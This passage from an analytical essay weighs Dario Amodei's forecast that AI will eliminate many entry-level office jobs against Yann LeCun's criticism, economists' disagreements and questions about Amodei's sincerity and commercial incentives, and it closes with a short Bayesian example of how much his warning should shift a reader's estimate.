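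The warning is most useful to governments, but it may most frighten the people who can do least about it. That is a good reason to repeat it with its time limit and hedges, which the headlines of May 2026 often left out. It doesn't justify Amodei keeping quiet about a risk he thinks is real.

### An AI scientist forecasting the labour market

LeCun also objects that Amodei is speaking outside his field. In April 2026 he wrote on X that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing about the effects of technological revolutions on the labor market". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong* presents the post as a reply to the Fox interview, so LeCun was criticizing the Fox remarks about a month before ANI's story made them news again. The article misstates Amodei's forecast as the loss of half of "tech jobs".

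LeCun applied the same rule to other AI scientists, including himself. Capacity quotes him as telling people not to listen to "him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic". In a follow-up post, LeCun (2026) named economists to listen to instead, including Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, David Autor and Philippe Aghion.

LeCun is right that economists know more about how employers respond to new machines, and Amodei has overestimated how quickly businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's own head of economics has found no significant effect on the labour market so far. But the economists on LeCun's list disagree. Acemoglu expects AI to take over little work within ten years, while Brynjolfsson has found some of the strongest evidence that it is already reducing young people's employment.

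The forecast also depends on what AI will be able to do, which Amodei knows better than the economists do, and Acemoglu admits that he underestimated AI's progress. A good forecast needs knowledge of both AI and economics, and neither group has a strong record outside its own field.

Two weeks later, LeCun went against his own advice by predicting in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that everyone would become a boss managing AI agents. He also said this technological revolution was not "qualitatively different" from earlier ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, likewise draws hope from history, writing that a lamplighter who saw today's prosperity would find it unimaginable.

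### Sincere, consistent or right?

Amodei could believe his warning without acting on it, and neither his beliefs nor his actions show whether half of entry-level office jobs will disappear.

Doubts about Amodei's sincerity grew in May 2026, when he sounded more hopeful on stage with Jamie Dimon. Lichtenberg suggested that either new evidence had changed Amodei's mind or the "bloodbath" talk had become too damaging while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and facing uncertain regulation. Newport favoured a commercial explanation, saying in an interview for PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026) that AI leaders dropped the message about jobs around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about selling shares. He also said Amodei had taken back the 50 percent forecast.

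The dates don't fit any of these explanations very well. Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that he was "still the same order of concern" when she asked about the forecast, according to Telecom Live's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who keeps warning AI will wipe millions*. A photo caption in Egypt Independent dates an interview for the same Bloomberg programme to 30 April, five days before the event with Dimon. The film's summary also lists his point about automating 90 percent of a job, so he seems to have been making the hopeful argument and the gloomy one at about the same time. He returned to the warning in June, only months before the share offering, so any attempt to calm investors didn't last long.

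The setting may explain more. On 5 May Amodei was speaking at a press briefing on financial services, next to the head of a large bank, and dwelling on how many bankers AI might replace would have been tactless. He could have avoided the subject for commercial reasons without having changed his mind or lied.

There is also some evidence that Amodei will give up money for his beliefs. He told Chang that Anthropic had cut off access to its models in China at a cost of "several hundred million", when that was a significant part of its revenue. This is better evidence of his sincerity about China than about jobs. Newport, one of the industry's harshest critics, also gives a reason to think AI leaders mostly mean what they say. He told PBS that they probably talk like this mainly because such beliefs are normal in Silicon Valley's culture.

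Whether Amodei acts consistently is harder to judge. He writes that Anthropic "always" does as much as it can to help customers do more with their existing staff, but the company also sells agents that do the work of junior bankers. Figures on how junior hiring changed at its largest customers after they adopted Claude would help show which matters more in practice.

Amodei's forecast could be right or wrong whether or not he is sincere and consistent. His commercial interest affects only how much weight his word deserves. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that he is right, and that he would certainly give the warning if he were. If he would be 80 percent likely to give it even if it were false, because it sells AI, hearing it should raise her estimate only to 24 percent. If that likelihood were just 20 percent, her estimate should rise to 56 percent.

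Amodei sees Anthropic's models before the public does, so he may have good reasons for his forecast that outsiders can't examine. Readers who dismiss everything he says as marketing ignore what he may know, but trusting him completely is risky because his company gains if employers believe him. His word matters less on how many junior staff employers are hiring, which outsiders can check for themselves.
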